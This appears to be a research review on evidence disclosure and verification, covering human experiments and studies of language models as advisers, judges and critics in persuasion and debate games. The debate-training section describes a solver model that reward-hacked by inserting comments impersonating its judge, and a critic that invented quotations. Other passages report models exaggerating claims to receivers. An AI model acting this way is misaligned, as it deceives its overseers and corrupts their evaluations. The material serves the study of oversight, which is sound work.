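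For example, a conference organizer wants to know whether an AI-written schedule satisfies 100 requirements. She tests one randomly chosen requirement per check and performs 90% of her checks correctly. If one requirement fails, each check has only a 0.9% chance of exposing it, so the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. She is almost certain to make a mistake in 332 checks, so the theorem no longer gives any useful assurance that she will accept a good schedule.

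Random checking is a poor method here. She could instead go through the whole list twice, which takes only 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, misses a single conflict 1% of the time.

Checking works much better for a robust claim. If the claim is that two thirds of a large literature supports a conclusion, a correct check exposes a false claim about a quarter of the time. A receiver whose checks are 90% reliable needs 12 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim within the same 5% limit, but she is guaranteed only a 28% chance of accepting a true one, even if the adviser always answers well. With 99% reliability, she needs 11 checks, and the guarantee rises to 90%. Robustness reduces the number of checks she needs, but she still has to be reliable on each one.

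Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify a matrix product with the same total effort. If she multiplies the matrices herself, they assume she does so correctly 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. If she instead performs five of Freivalds' checks, she accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. This comparison depends on how demanding they assume the full multiplication is. If it were half as demanding, she would accept a wrong product at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time by multiplying the matrices herself.

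Zhang and colleagues didn't test these figures on people. Breaking up an argument also doesn't always make it easier to judge. They cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

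## Do people draw the inferences that the theory needs?

In most of these models, receivers draw the correct inference from silence, and advisers reveal unwelcome facts only when they benefit from doing so. But in experiments, many receivers are not skeptical enough of silence or hand-picked evidence, and a minority of advisers refuse to mislead even though honesty costs them money.

### What people infer from silence

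*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling in a simple game. In the main study, 212 students at New York University played 45 rounds in pairs, with new partners and randomly assigned roles each round. The adviser saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it or say nothing, but he couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. She earned more the closer she came, and he earned more the higher she guessed. In theory, every adviser with a 2 or more should report it, and the receiver should take silence to mean 1.

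Advisers reported their number about 98% of the time when it was a 4 or a 5, 89% when it was a 3, 41% when it was a 2 and 6% when it was a 1. Unraveling therefore happened for the higher numbers but stalled at 2. The numbers that advisers hid averaged 1.58, but receivers who heard nothing guessed 2.02 on average, so an adviser with a 2 had nothing to gain by reporting it.

Most advisers responded sensibly to these guesses. Excluding the 2s, for which either choice paid about the same, they made the less profitable choice only 5% of the time. Receivers did worse. The best guess after silence was 1.5, which they chose a quarter of the time. Another 18% of their guesses were 3, which would have been right if silence had meant nothing.

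Receivers still learned a lot. If nobody had reported anything, their average squared error would have been at least 2. With the reports advisers actually made, a receiver who interpreted silence correctly would have had an error of 0.2. The guesses people made after silence imply an error of about 0.5.

These figures come from a 2015 draft. The published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), also reports participants' stated beliefs. Advisers' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, but many receivers were not skeptical enough.

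Receivers in the main study never found out which numbers advisers had hidden. Jin and colleagues designed it this way because shoppers rarely find out what a seller left off a label, such as how much fat a salad dressing contained. In another experiment, where everyone saw the true number after each round, play moved toward full disclosure.

Less direct information helped less. Telling participants the average number that advisers had reported had no effect. The 2015 draft found that receivers guessed better after seeing how often advisers had reported each number, but a 2018 revision found no significant effect.

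Receivers may also miss what one disclosure implies about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which advisers could disclose either one attribute or two. When they could disclose two, they revealed more unfavorable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. But receivers were no more suspicious than when advisers could disclose just one attribute.

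### How far people discount hand-picked evidence

An adviser's silence gives the receiver a more obvious reason to wonder what is missing than a favorable exhibit does, because the exhibit looks like ordinary good news. To interpret it correctly, she has to think about the exhibits that the adviser left out. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured how well 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University accounted for such omissions.

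A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls lettered A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The adviser saw the color of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the adviser earned more the higher her answer was.

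The researchers also varied whether the adviser chose from only as many balls as he could show, from 10, or from 50, and everyone knew the number. If the adviser has only one ball and shows an A, the chance that the urn is red rises from 50% to 82%. But an adviser with 50 balls has at least one A 99.5% of the time even if the urn is yellow. If advisers with 50 balls always showed their best one, an A would be almost no evidence that the urn is red.

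Receivers understood part of this. After seeing an A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average when the adviser had one ball and at 64% when he had 50. To see whether they discounted enough, Farina and colleagues compared their answers with the best possible answers given what advisers actually did:

| What the adviser could show | How much receivers lowered their answers | How much they should have |
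|---|---|---|
| 1 ball out of 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 ball out of 50 | 17 points | 26 points |
| 3 balls out of 10 | 25 points | 31 points |
| 3 balls out of 50 | 28 points | 43 points |

(The figures are percentage points, compared with equally good letters from an adviser who had no spare balls.)

Receivers made about two thirds of the right adjustment in three of the four cases and four fifths in the other. They misjudged hand-picked evidence about as much as they misjudged silence. Their answers were 10 to 15 points too high when advisers with no spare balls showed nothing, and 5 to 12 points too high when advisers chose from a larger pool.

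Hand-picked evidence did more harm overall because it was much more common. Advisers without spare balls held back about a third of the balls they could have shown. Those with 10 or 50 balls showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, since they almost always had something good to show. A rule forcing them to show the maximum would have changed little.

Farina and colleagues find that a simple mixture of receivers can explain these errors. Some reason correctly, and others take whatever they see at face value.

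Feedback did not fix the problem here. After every round, participants saw the color of the urn and all the balls that the adviser had, and the results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. Perhaps participants learned too little from each round. In Jin and colleagues' game, a receiver who guessed 3 and then saw a 1 knew that she had guessed too high. In this experiment, a receiver who sees an A and puts the chance of a red urn at 80% will find that the urn is red about half the time even if the A meant nothing.

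### Advisers who refuse to mislead

The theory doesn't predict how some advisers behaved. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls like everyone else, but when it was yellow, they often showed their worst. Farina and colleagues call these advisers *deception averse*. They couldn't lie in this game, but they seemed unwilling to use true evidence to create a false impression.

They made up 17% of the advisers who could show three balls out of 50. They earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for advisers who played roughly as the theory predicts, so their scruples cost them about 17 cents a round.

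A few such advisers can make hand-picked evidence much more informative. Suppose that a quarter of advisers with a yellow urn show a bad ball, and everyone else shows an A. A bad ball then proves that the urn is yellow, and an A raises the chance of red to 57%. Farina and colleagues measured how much receivers could learn, and did learn, by the correlation between the color of the urn and the receiver's answer:

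| Balls shown | If advisers had followed the theory | If receivers had interpreted actual advisers correctly | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When the adviser could choose which one of 50 balls to show, receivers learned more than the theory predicts, even though they were too trusting. The evidence should have been almost uninformative, but some advisers didn't exploit their freedom to choose.

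Advisers' scruples also complicate the case for mandatory disclosure. An adviser with a yellow urn and a single A may hide the A because it would mislead the receiver, and mandatory disclosure would force him to show it. When Farina and colleagues simulated such a duty for advisers with one ball, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before and rose only to 0.34 if their answers were correct on average.

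People seem to mind lying more than omitting the truth. In experiments where advisers can say anything, they typically reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts, which Cai and Wang (2006) attributed to an aversion to lying. But only 2.4% of the participants in Jin and colleagues' main study always reported their number. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may feel differently about omission and lying.

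### Who should choose what to check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested the problem of Glazer and Rubinstein's employer, who could check only one of an applicant's two skills. The adviser gets two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and tells the receiver what they are, truthfully or not. The receiver then sees one card and accepts or rejects the hand. The adviser always wants her to accept, but she wants to accept only if the cards add up to at least 11. In one version of the game the receiver picks which card she sees, and in the other the adviser picks it.

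If she saw no cards and learned nothing from what he said, she would do best to reject every hand, and she would be wrong 44% of the time. If she looked at one card at random and ignored his claims, she would be wrong 25% of the time. In theory, she can reduce this to 19% in both versions by accepting exactly the hands that contain a 7 or higher.

When the adviser picks the card, this outcome is easy to reach. He shows his higher card, and she accepts if it is at least 7. When she picks the card, reaching it depends on how he lies. Suppose he claims a 7 and a 4, and she confirms the 7. If advisers exaggerate only as much as they need to, the other card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Three of those four hands are bad, so she should reject, and she would have done better to check the 4. Checking the higher claim works only if advisers spread their lies over different numbers, for example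 by calling a 3 a 6 and a 2 a 5.

In the experiment, when advisers picked which card the receiver would check, they usually showed their stronger one and exaggerated the other. When receivers picked, advisers still usually exaggerated the weaker card, but receivers were less consistent in their choice and so saw the stronger card less often. Receivers earned less than the theoretical best in both cases, and their earnings did not differ significantly between the two. An earlier version of the paper (2018) suggests that this could explain why examiners and employers often let candidates choose which subject or skill to demonstrate.

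Some advisers admitted that they had a bad hand. Burdea and colleagues calculated which of several strategies would have earned receivers the most against the advisers they faced. The best was one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules, and it took these admissions into account. It was hard for dishonest advisers to exploit and let receivers benefit from the honest ones.

### Why a promise can help after all

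Hart, Kremer and Perry proved that, under certain conditions, a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to how she will reward evidence. Osun and Ozbay tested this in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, but found that when receivers could commit, they judged advisers more accurately, and advisers earned more overall.

Their explanation is that some people dislike hiding bad evidence and may show it even if that lowers their reward. A receiver who can commit can design her rewards with these people in mind.

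The earlier example with job applicants shows how this could work. Suppose 90% of applicants have an exact test result, and anyone who hides a result feels bad enough that they would give up 0.1 in wages to avoid the feeling. If the employer can't commit to wages in advance, she pays silent applicants 0.25. Applicants with results below 0.15 still hide them, and her average squared error is 0.019. If she can commit, she can promise 0.31 to silent applicants and at least 0.21 to anyone who shows a result. Nobody then gains by hiding, and her error falls to 0.015. She has to promise this in advance because, once she has seen a result of 0.05, she would rather pay 0.05.

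Without that discomfort, as the earlier example showed, no promise would help her.

### Food labels and hygiene grades

Outside the laboratory, sellers often don't disclose facts they could prove. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattiest ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings, the labels should not have hurt their sales.

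Jin and Leslie (2003) studied restaurants in Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Farina and colleagues cite the study as evidence that businesses conceal more than the theory predicts.

But silence in a real market can have other causes. Jin and colleagues note that disclosure may be expensive or hard for customers to understand, that customers may already have the information, and that a drug company may fear lawsuits if it discusses its products' risks. Their laboratory game removed all these causes, and advisers still hid low numbers. The field studies show that the problem exists in real markets, and the experiment makes it more likely that receivers' mistakes are part of the cause.

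Companies also select what they promote. Farina and colleagues mention a finding by Koehler and Mercer (2009) that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. Each advertised return may be accurate, but an investor who doesn't think about the other funds will overrate the company.

Mandatory disclosure can change the facts being disclosed as well as what people know about them. For example, a surgeon can improve her record by choosing lower-risk patients. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that report cards on heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes.

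### How this changes the evidence a receiver needs

A receiver who trusts silence too much needs more evidence than the theory implies, because she doesn't infer bad news from silence. She has to learn it another way, and might demand particular documents, run her own check, or hear from a rival adviser.

More evidence of the same kind helps only if the adviser can't be too selective. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers who saw all three of an adviser's balls learned more than a perfect reasoner would have learned from one, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.46. But when the adviser had 50 balls, receivers who saw three did no better than those who saw one. A receiver in that position would gain more from choosing a ball herself or having someone choose one at random.

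A client needs less evidence if her expert tends to be honest even when unchecked. The builder in the earlier example could pad a bill by $1,000 and would lose $9,000 if caught, so his client had to catch padding at least 10% of the time to deter him. If padding a bill bothered him as much as losing $500, catching it 5% of the time would be enough.

But she can rarely tell which advisers have such scruples. Even if a quarter of builders would never pad a bill, she still needs the 10% rate to deter those who feel no guilt. Honest builders reduce the damage if she checks too little, but she can't check less without accepting some padded bills.

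The two tendencies can also mask each other's effects. Receivers who saw one ball out of 50 did better than the theory predicts because some advisers were honest, and their honesty made up for the receivers' mistakes. Receivers would have made the same mistakes with an unscrupulous adviser, but nothing would have offset them. Advisers who avoid deception also earn less, so a business that pays or promotes people for persuading customers may end up with a smaller share of them than a random group of students would have.

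The stakes in these experiments were small. In Jin and colleagues' main study, a receiver who guessed 2 instead of 1.5 after silence lost 1.4 cents on average, and one who guessed 3 lost 13 cents. Higher stakes might make receivers think harder, but they would also give advisers more to gain from misleading them. Someone who gives up 17 cents a round to avoid deceiving a stranger might not give up a commission of several thousand dollars.

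Most participants in both Jin and colleagues' main study and the urn experiment were students at selective American universities. When Jin and colleagues repeated their study at Harvard with 120 people, only 55% of whom were undergraduates, the results were not significantly different. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how older people or professionals would behave.

The experiments also made the receiver's task easier than it usually is. Participants in the urn experiment knew how many balls the adviser had, while an investor rarely knows how many projects a company has tried. Participants also played the same game for 30 rounds and saw the whole truth after each one, but a homeowner may replace her roof only once or twice in her life.

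## What happens when language models give or check the advice?

Researchers can have language models play both adviser and receiver and run thousands of rounds cheaply. The payoffs are usually just sentences in a prompt. For example, the prompt may say that the adviser earns more when the receiver overestimates something, but the model playing the adviser may or may not act as if it had that incentive.

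### Advisers that give their bias away

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the role of the roofer whose claims nobody can check. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message to a receiver. It knew that its payoff was highest when the receiver's action exceeded the number by a set amount, called the bias. When the bias is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two vague messages. The models instead usually reported the true number plus the bias, like a roofer who finds 30% damage and says 42%.

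A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, but most chatbot users don't know their adviser's bias. On a scale from 0 (the messages convey nothing) to 1 (they convey everything), the models scored 0.82 at this bias, compared with 0.18 in the equilibrium. Prompts that told the models to maximize their own payoff produced almost the same messages as prompts that stressed honesty. But when a prompt revealed how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. They could be strategically vague but rarely were unless the prompt steered them toward it.

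Models can also fail to profit from private information when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models negotiated a price, and in some rounds only one side was fully informed. The informed side did worse with all five models, although theory predicts that it should gain. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 as the buyer took about 70% of the gains from trade.

### A limited budget of checks

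*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) adds checks in a game called MixTalk. The adviser is a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim, or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver has tools for checking half of them. The adviser reports scores for as many attributes as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short written case. The receiver can then make a limited number of checks, with a limit of 2 to 4 when there are 12 attributes and 3 to 8 when there are 24. Finally, the receiver estimates every attribute, including those the adviser left out.

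The adviser gets a higher reward when estimates of some attributes are accurate and when estimates of others are high. Each claim slightly reduces the adviser's reward, and the adviser loses its whole reward for persuasion if a fully reliable check contradicts it. The receiver's reward is its accuracy minus a penalty for its checks.

Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing in each size of game. These are the average results with 24 attributes:

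| Model | Payoff as adviser | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better advisers tend to be worse receivers. This is true of four of the five models, but GPT-4.1-mini was the worst in both roles, and the correlation nearly disappears when it is included. All five models were about equally accurate as receivers, so the differences in their payoffs came almost entirely from what they spent on checks.

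Some of that spending was wasteful. The researchers calculated which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent, then added these figures and a spending limit to Grok's prompt. In the large game, Grok's checking costs fell by about 19% with no loss of accuracy, and its payoff rose by 6.5%.

The models also differed in how much they lied. Kimi and Grok exaggerated uncheckable attributes about equally in the large game, but Kimi misstated checkable ones about twice as much, and receivers caught it more often. Although prompted to persuade the receiver and maximize its payoff, GPT-4.1-mini made practically no false claims of either kind and instead left out unhelpful attributes.

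Receivers drew only weak conclusions from such omissions. In the small game, they estimated missing attributes at slightly below the average, and in the large game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated them at about the average. People in the earlier experiments were also too trusting of omissions. The models' weak conclusions may have been partly justified here, because advisers also left out attributes to save the cost of claiming them.

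To see how checking affects lying, the researchers had Grok advise GPT-5-mini under three sets of rules:

| What the receiver can check | What the adviser did | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | lied much more, about all kinds of attributes | lowest |
| Some claims, at a cost | lied less | in between |
| Every attribute the adviser states | rarely lied about checkable facts, but left out unfavorable ones | highest |

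As checking improved, the adviser lied less and left out more, but the receiver still became better informed. An adviser gains little by leaving things out if the receiver can verify every stated claim and assumes the worst about the rest. The omissions therefore suggest either that GPT-5-mini was not skeptical enough or that claims cost too much. The comparison covers only one pair of models. The version without checks also made claims free, which by itself would encourage the adviser to make more claims, true or false.

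### When one check did as well as four

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one copy of GPT-4.1 act as a trader and another as a risk manager. The trader proposed a trade and could attach four checkable claims, such as whether it was hedging or speculating and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals in the main tests and checked one, two or all four of the claims:

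| Claims checked per audit | Audits that found a problem | Approved trades that broke the rules | Borderline trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of one random check was enough to keep the trader honest, but the payoffs they used could not have deterred a trader who cared only about money. In their standard setting, the trader gained 1 if a bad trade was approved and lost 2 if it was caught, so by the deterrence condition it had to expect detection at least a third of the time. Only 30% of proposals were audited, so even a perfect check of all four claims would not have reached that rate. When the researchers raised the gain to 2 and cut the penalty to 1, the required rate rose to two thirds, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules.

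The single check also never found a problem. If a full audit finds a problem 26% of the time, checking one claim at random should find one at least 6.5% of the time, or about 20 times in the roughly 300 audits. The trader may have reported differently in those rounds, or some problems may have shown up only when the risk manager compared two claims. Either way, the low rate of bad approvals can't be due to the single check catching lies.

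Audits made little difference. With no audits, the risk manager still approved more than 96% of borderline trades, and fewer than 1% of its approvals were bad. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 rarely succeeded in misreporting a bad trade, however the prompt described the payoffs.

The high approval rates come largely from the study's design. The researchers fixed the acceptance rule in advance: without an audit, the risk manager approved a borderline trade only if it came with suitable claims or was comfortably within the limits. Approvals therefore fell to 9% or less when the trader could not attach claims. The rule itself produced this "cost of silence", so the risk manager did not have to infer anything from missing claims. The researchers also designed every borderline trade to comply with the limits, so a risk manager that approved all of them would have made no mistakes.

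The study shows that a fixed rule can get a cooperative model to supply claims that someone could check. It provides much less evidence about how many checks would restrain an adviser that was trying to deceive. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that other models or prompts might give different results, and that they did not test free-form explanations without checkable claims.

### One adviser or two

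A receiver may gain more from a second adviser than from extra checks. In the single-adviser arrangement, which researchers usually call *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is in the judge's position.

In the early experiments, debate helped mainly when the advisers could see a text that the judge could not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An adviser arguing for a wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it, and a judge who hasn't read the text doesn't know what to ask for, but in a debate the rival adviser can quote the passage.

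Those experiments also made the single adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the adviser choose its own answer to programming and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer, and in the debate version a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The researchers scored the judges' verdicts so that correct and incorrect answers counted equally:

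| Adviser and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | How often judges did their own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
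| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

(The last column covers cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.)

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often summarized its opinion instead of working through the problem. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot say whether the critic's advantage over the judge or the judge's testing matters more.

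The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed little. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser who also argued for its own answer did not close the gap. For a receiver with a small budget, one independent critique is therefore better than a longer debate, provided she checks what the critic says.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with true beliefs and people who started with false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played every adviser. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, and went from 51% to 49% after a conversation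 with a single adviser, whom they could question.

The benefit to people is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group started below 50%, so tossing a coin would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, the group gave 53 correct answers out of 92, which is too few to rule out guessing. The single-adviser group also had less room to improve because it started higher. People's confidence was somewhat informative, since 74% of those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone who had read one. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

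Debate had mixed effects when the judges were models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. These results may differ from those on the programming problems partly because a judge can work through a critic's counterexample to a program but can check little in a 100-word speech about the history of aviation. Debate theory assumes that the argument will narrow to a point the judge can settle without help, which may not have happened in these debates.

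### What changes when advisers train on the judge

The advisers in these experiments followed prompts, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. Training rewarded the solver whenever the judge approved, even if the answer was wrong.

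With no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic that got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, which closed about 45% of the gap to a solver trained on the true answers (77.3%). Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of collapsing. This matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

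The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it didn't help with the normal judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

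Training also overrode the instructions in the prompt. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both groups became equally adversarial. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it soon went back to solving the problems, probably because a correct solution was the easiest way to win the judge's approval.

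Describing a payoff in a prompt therefore cannot show how a model would behave if it had been trained on that payoff. An adviser that reveals its bias in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, or seldom lies to the risk manager, may just be following habits from its earlier training. If a company later trained it to increase sales, those habits could change, and checks that had seemed sufficient might fail.

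Prompted experiments are more informative about receivers than about advisers. If a receiver checks more than is worthwhile, or accepts a critic's claims without testing them, it has that weakness regardless of the adviser's motives. These experiments can also reveal abilities, as when a hint led models to be strategically vague. MixTalk shows that at least one current model lies less when told in its instructions that the receiver can check, but it doesn't show how much checking a model trained to deceive would require.

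Kenton and colleagues' results also have limits. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and a model that persuaded the judge with a correct solution also helped the judge. We would not expect the same from a model rewarded for selling the more expensive of two equally good products.

### Whether users will check

All these receivers had instructions to judge the advice, but people who use an AI system have to decide for themselves whether checking is worth their time. Suppose 2% of its answers are wrong, an unnoticed error costs the user $100, and a check takes $5 worth of her time. A check then saves her $2 on average, so she does better to accept every answer. At an error rate of 10%, she would do better to check them all. A company could therefore slant up to 5% of the answers in ways that cost her $100 each before checking became worthwhile.

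*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes how such a habit might form. In its model, users adjust how they treat the system based on how much they trust it, the errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes. Some check everything that matters, and others check only when the stakes are high. Users who mainly want a lot of output quickly drift toward accepting whatever they get. The model is conceptual and uses no data, so it doesn't show how many people fall into each group.

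A user who stops checking answers notices fewer errors, which can make her even less inclined to check. If 20 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and she notices one error in ten without checking, she sees two errors and may conclude that the error rate is 0.2% instead of 2%. Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice because a wrong answer can look as competent as a right one.

The paper also argues that choices that make sense for each user can leave everyone worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A user who finds and reports an error, for instance, may help thousands of others, but she does all the work of finding it. The paper suggests that institutions set standards for checking and that AI systems produce answers that are easier to verify. If each claim came with a link to the exact passage that supports it, the check in the example might cost $1 instead of $5 and would be worth making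 even at an error rate of 2%.
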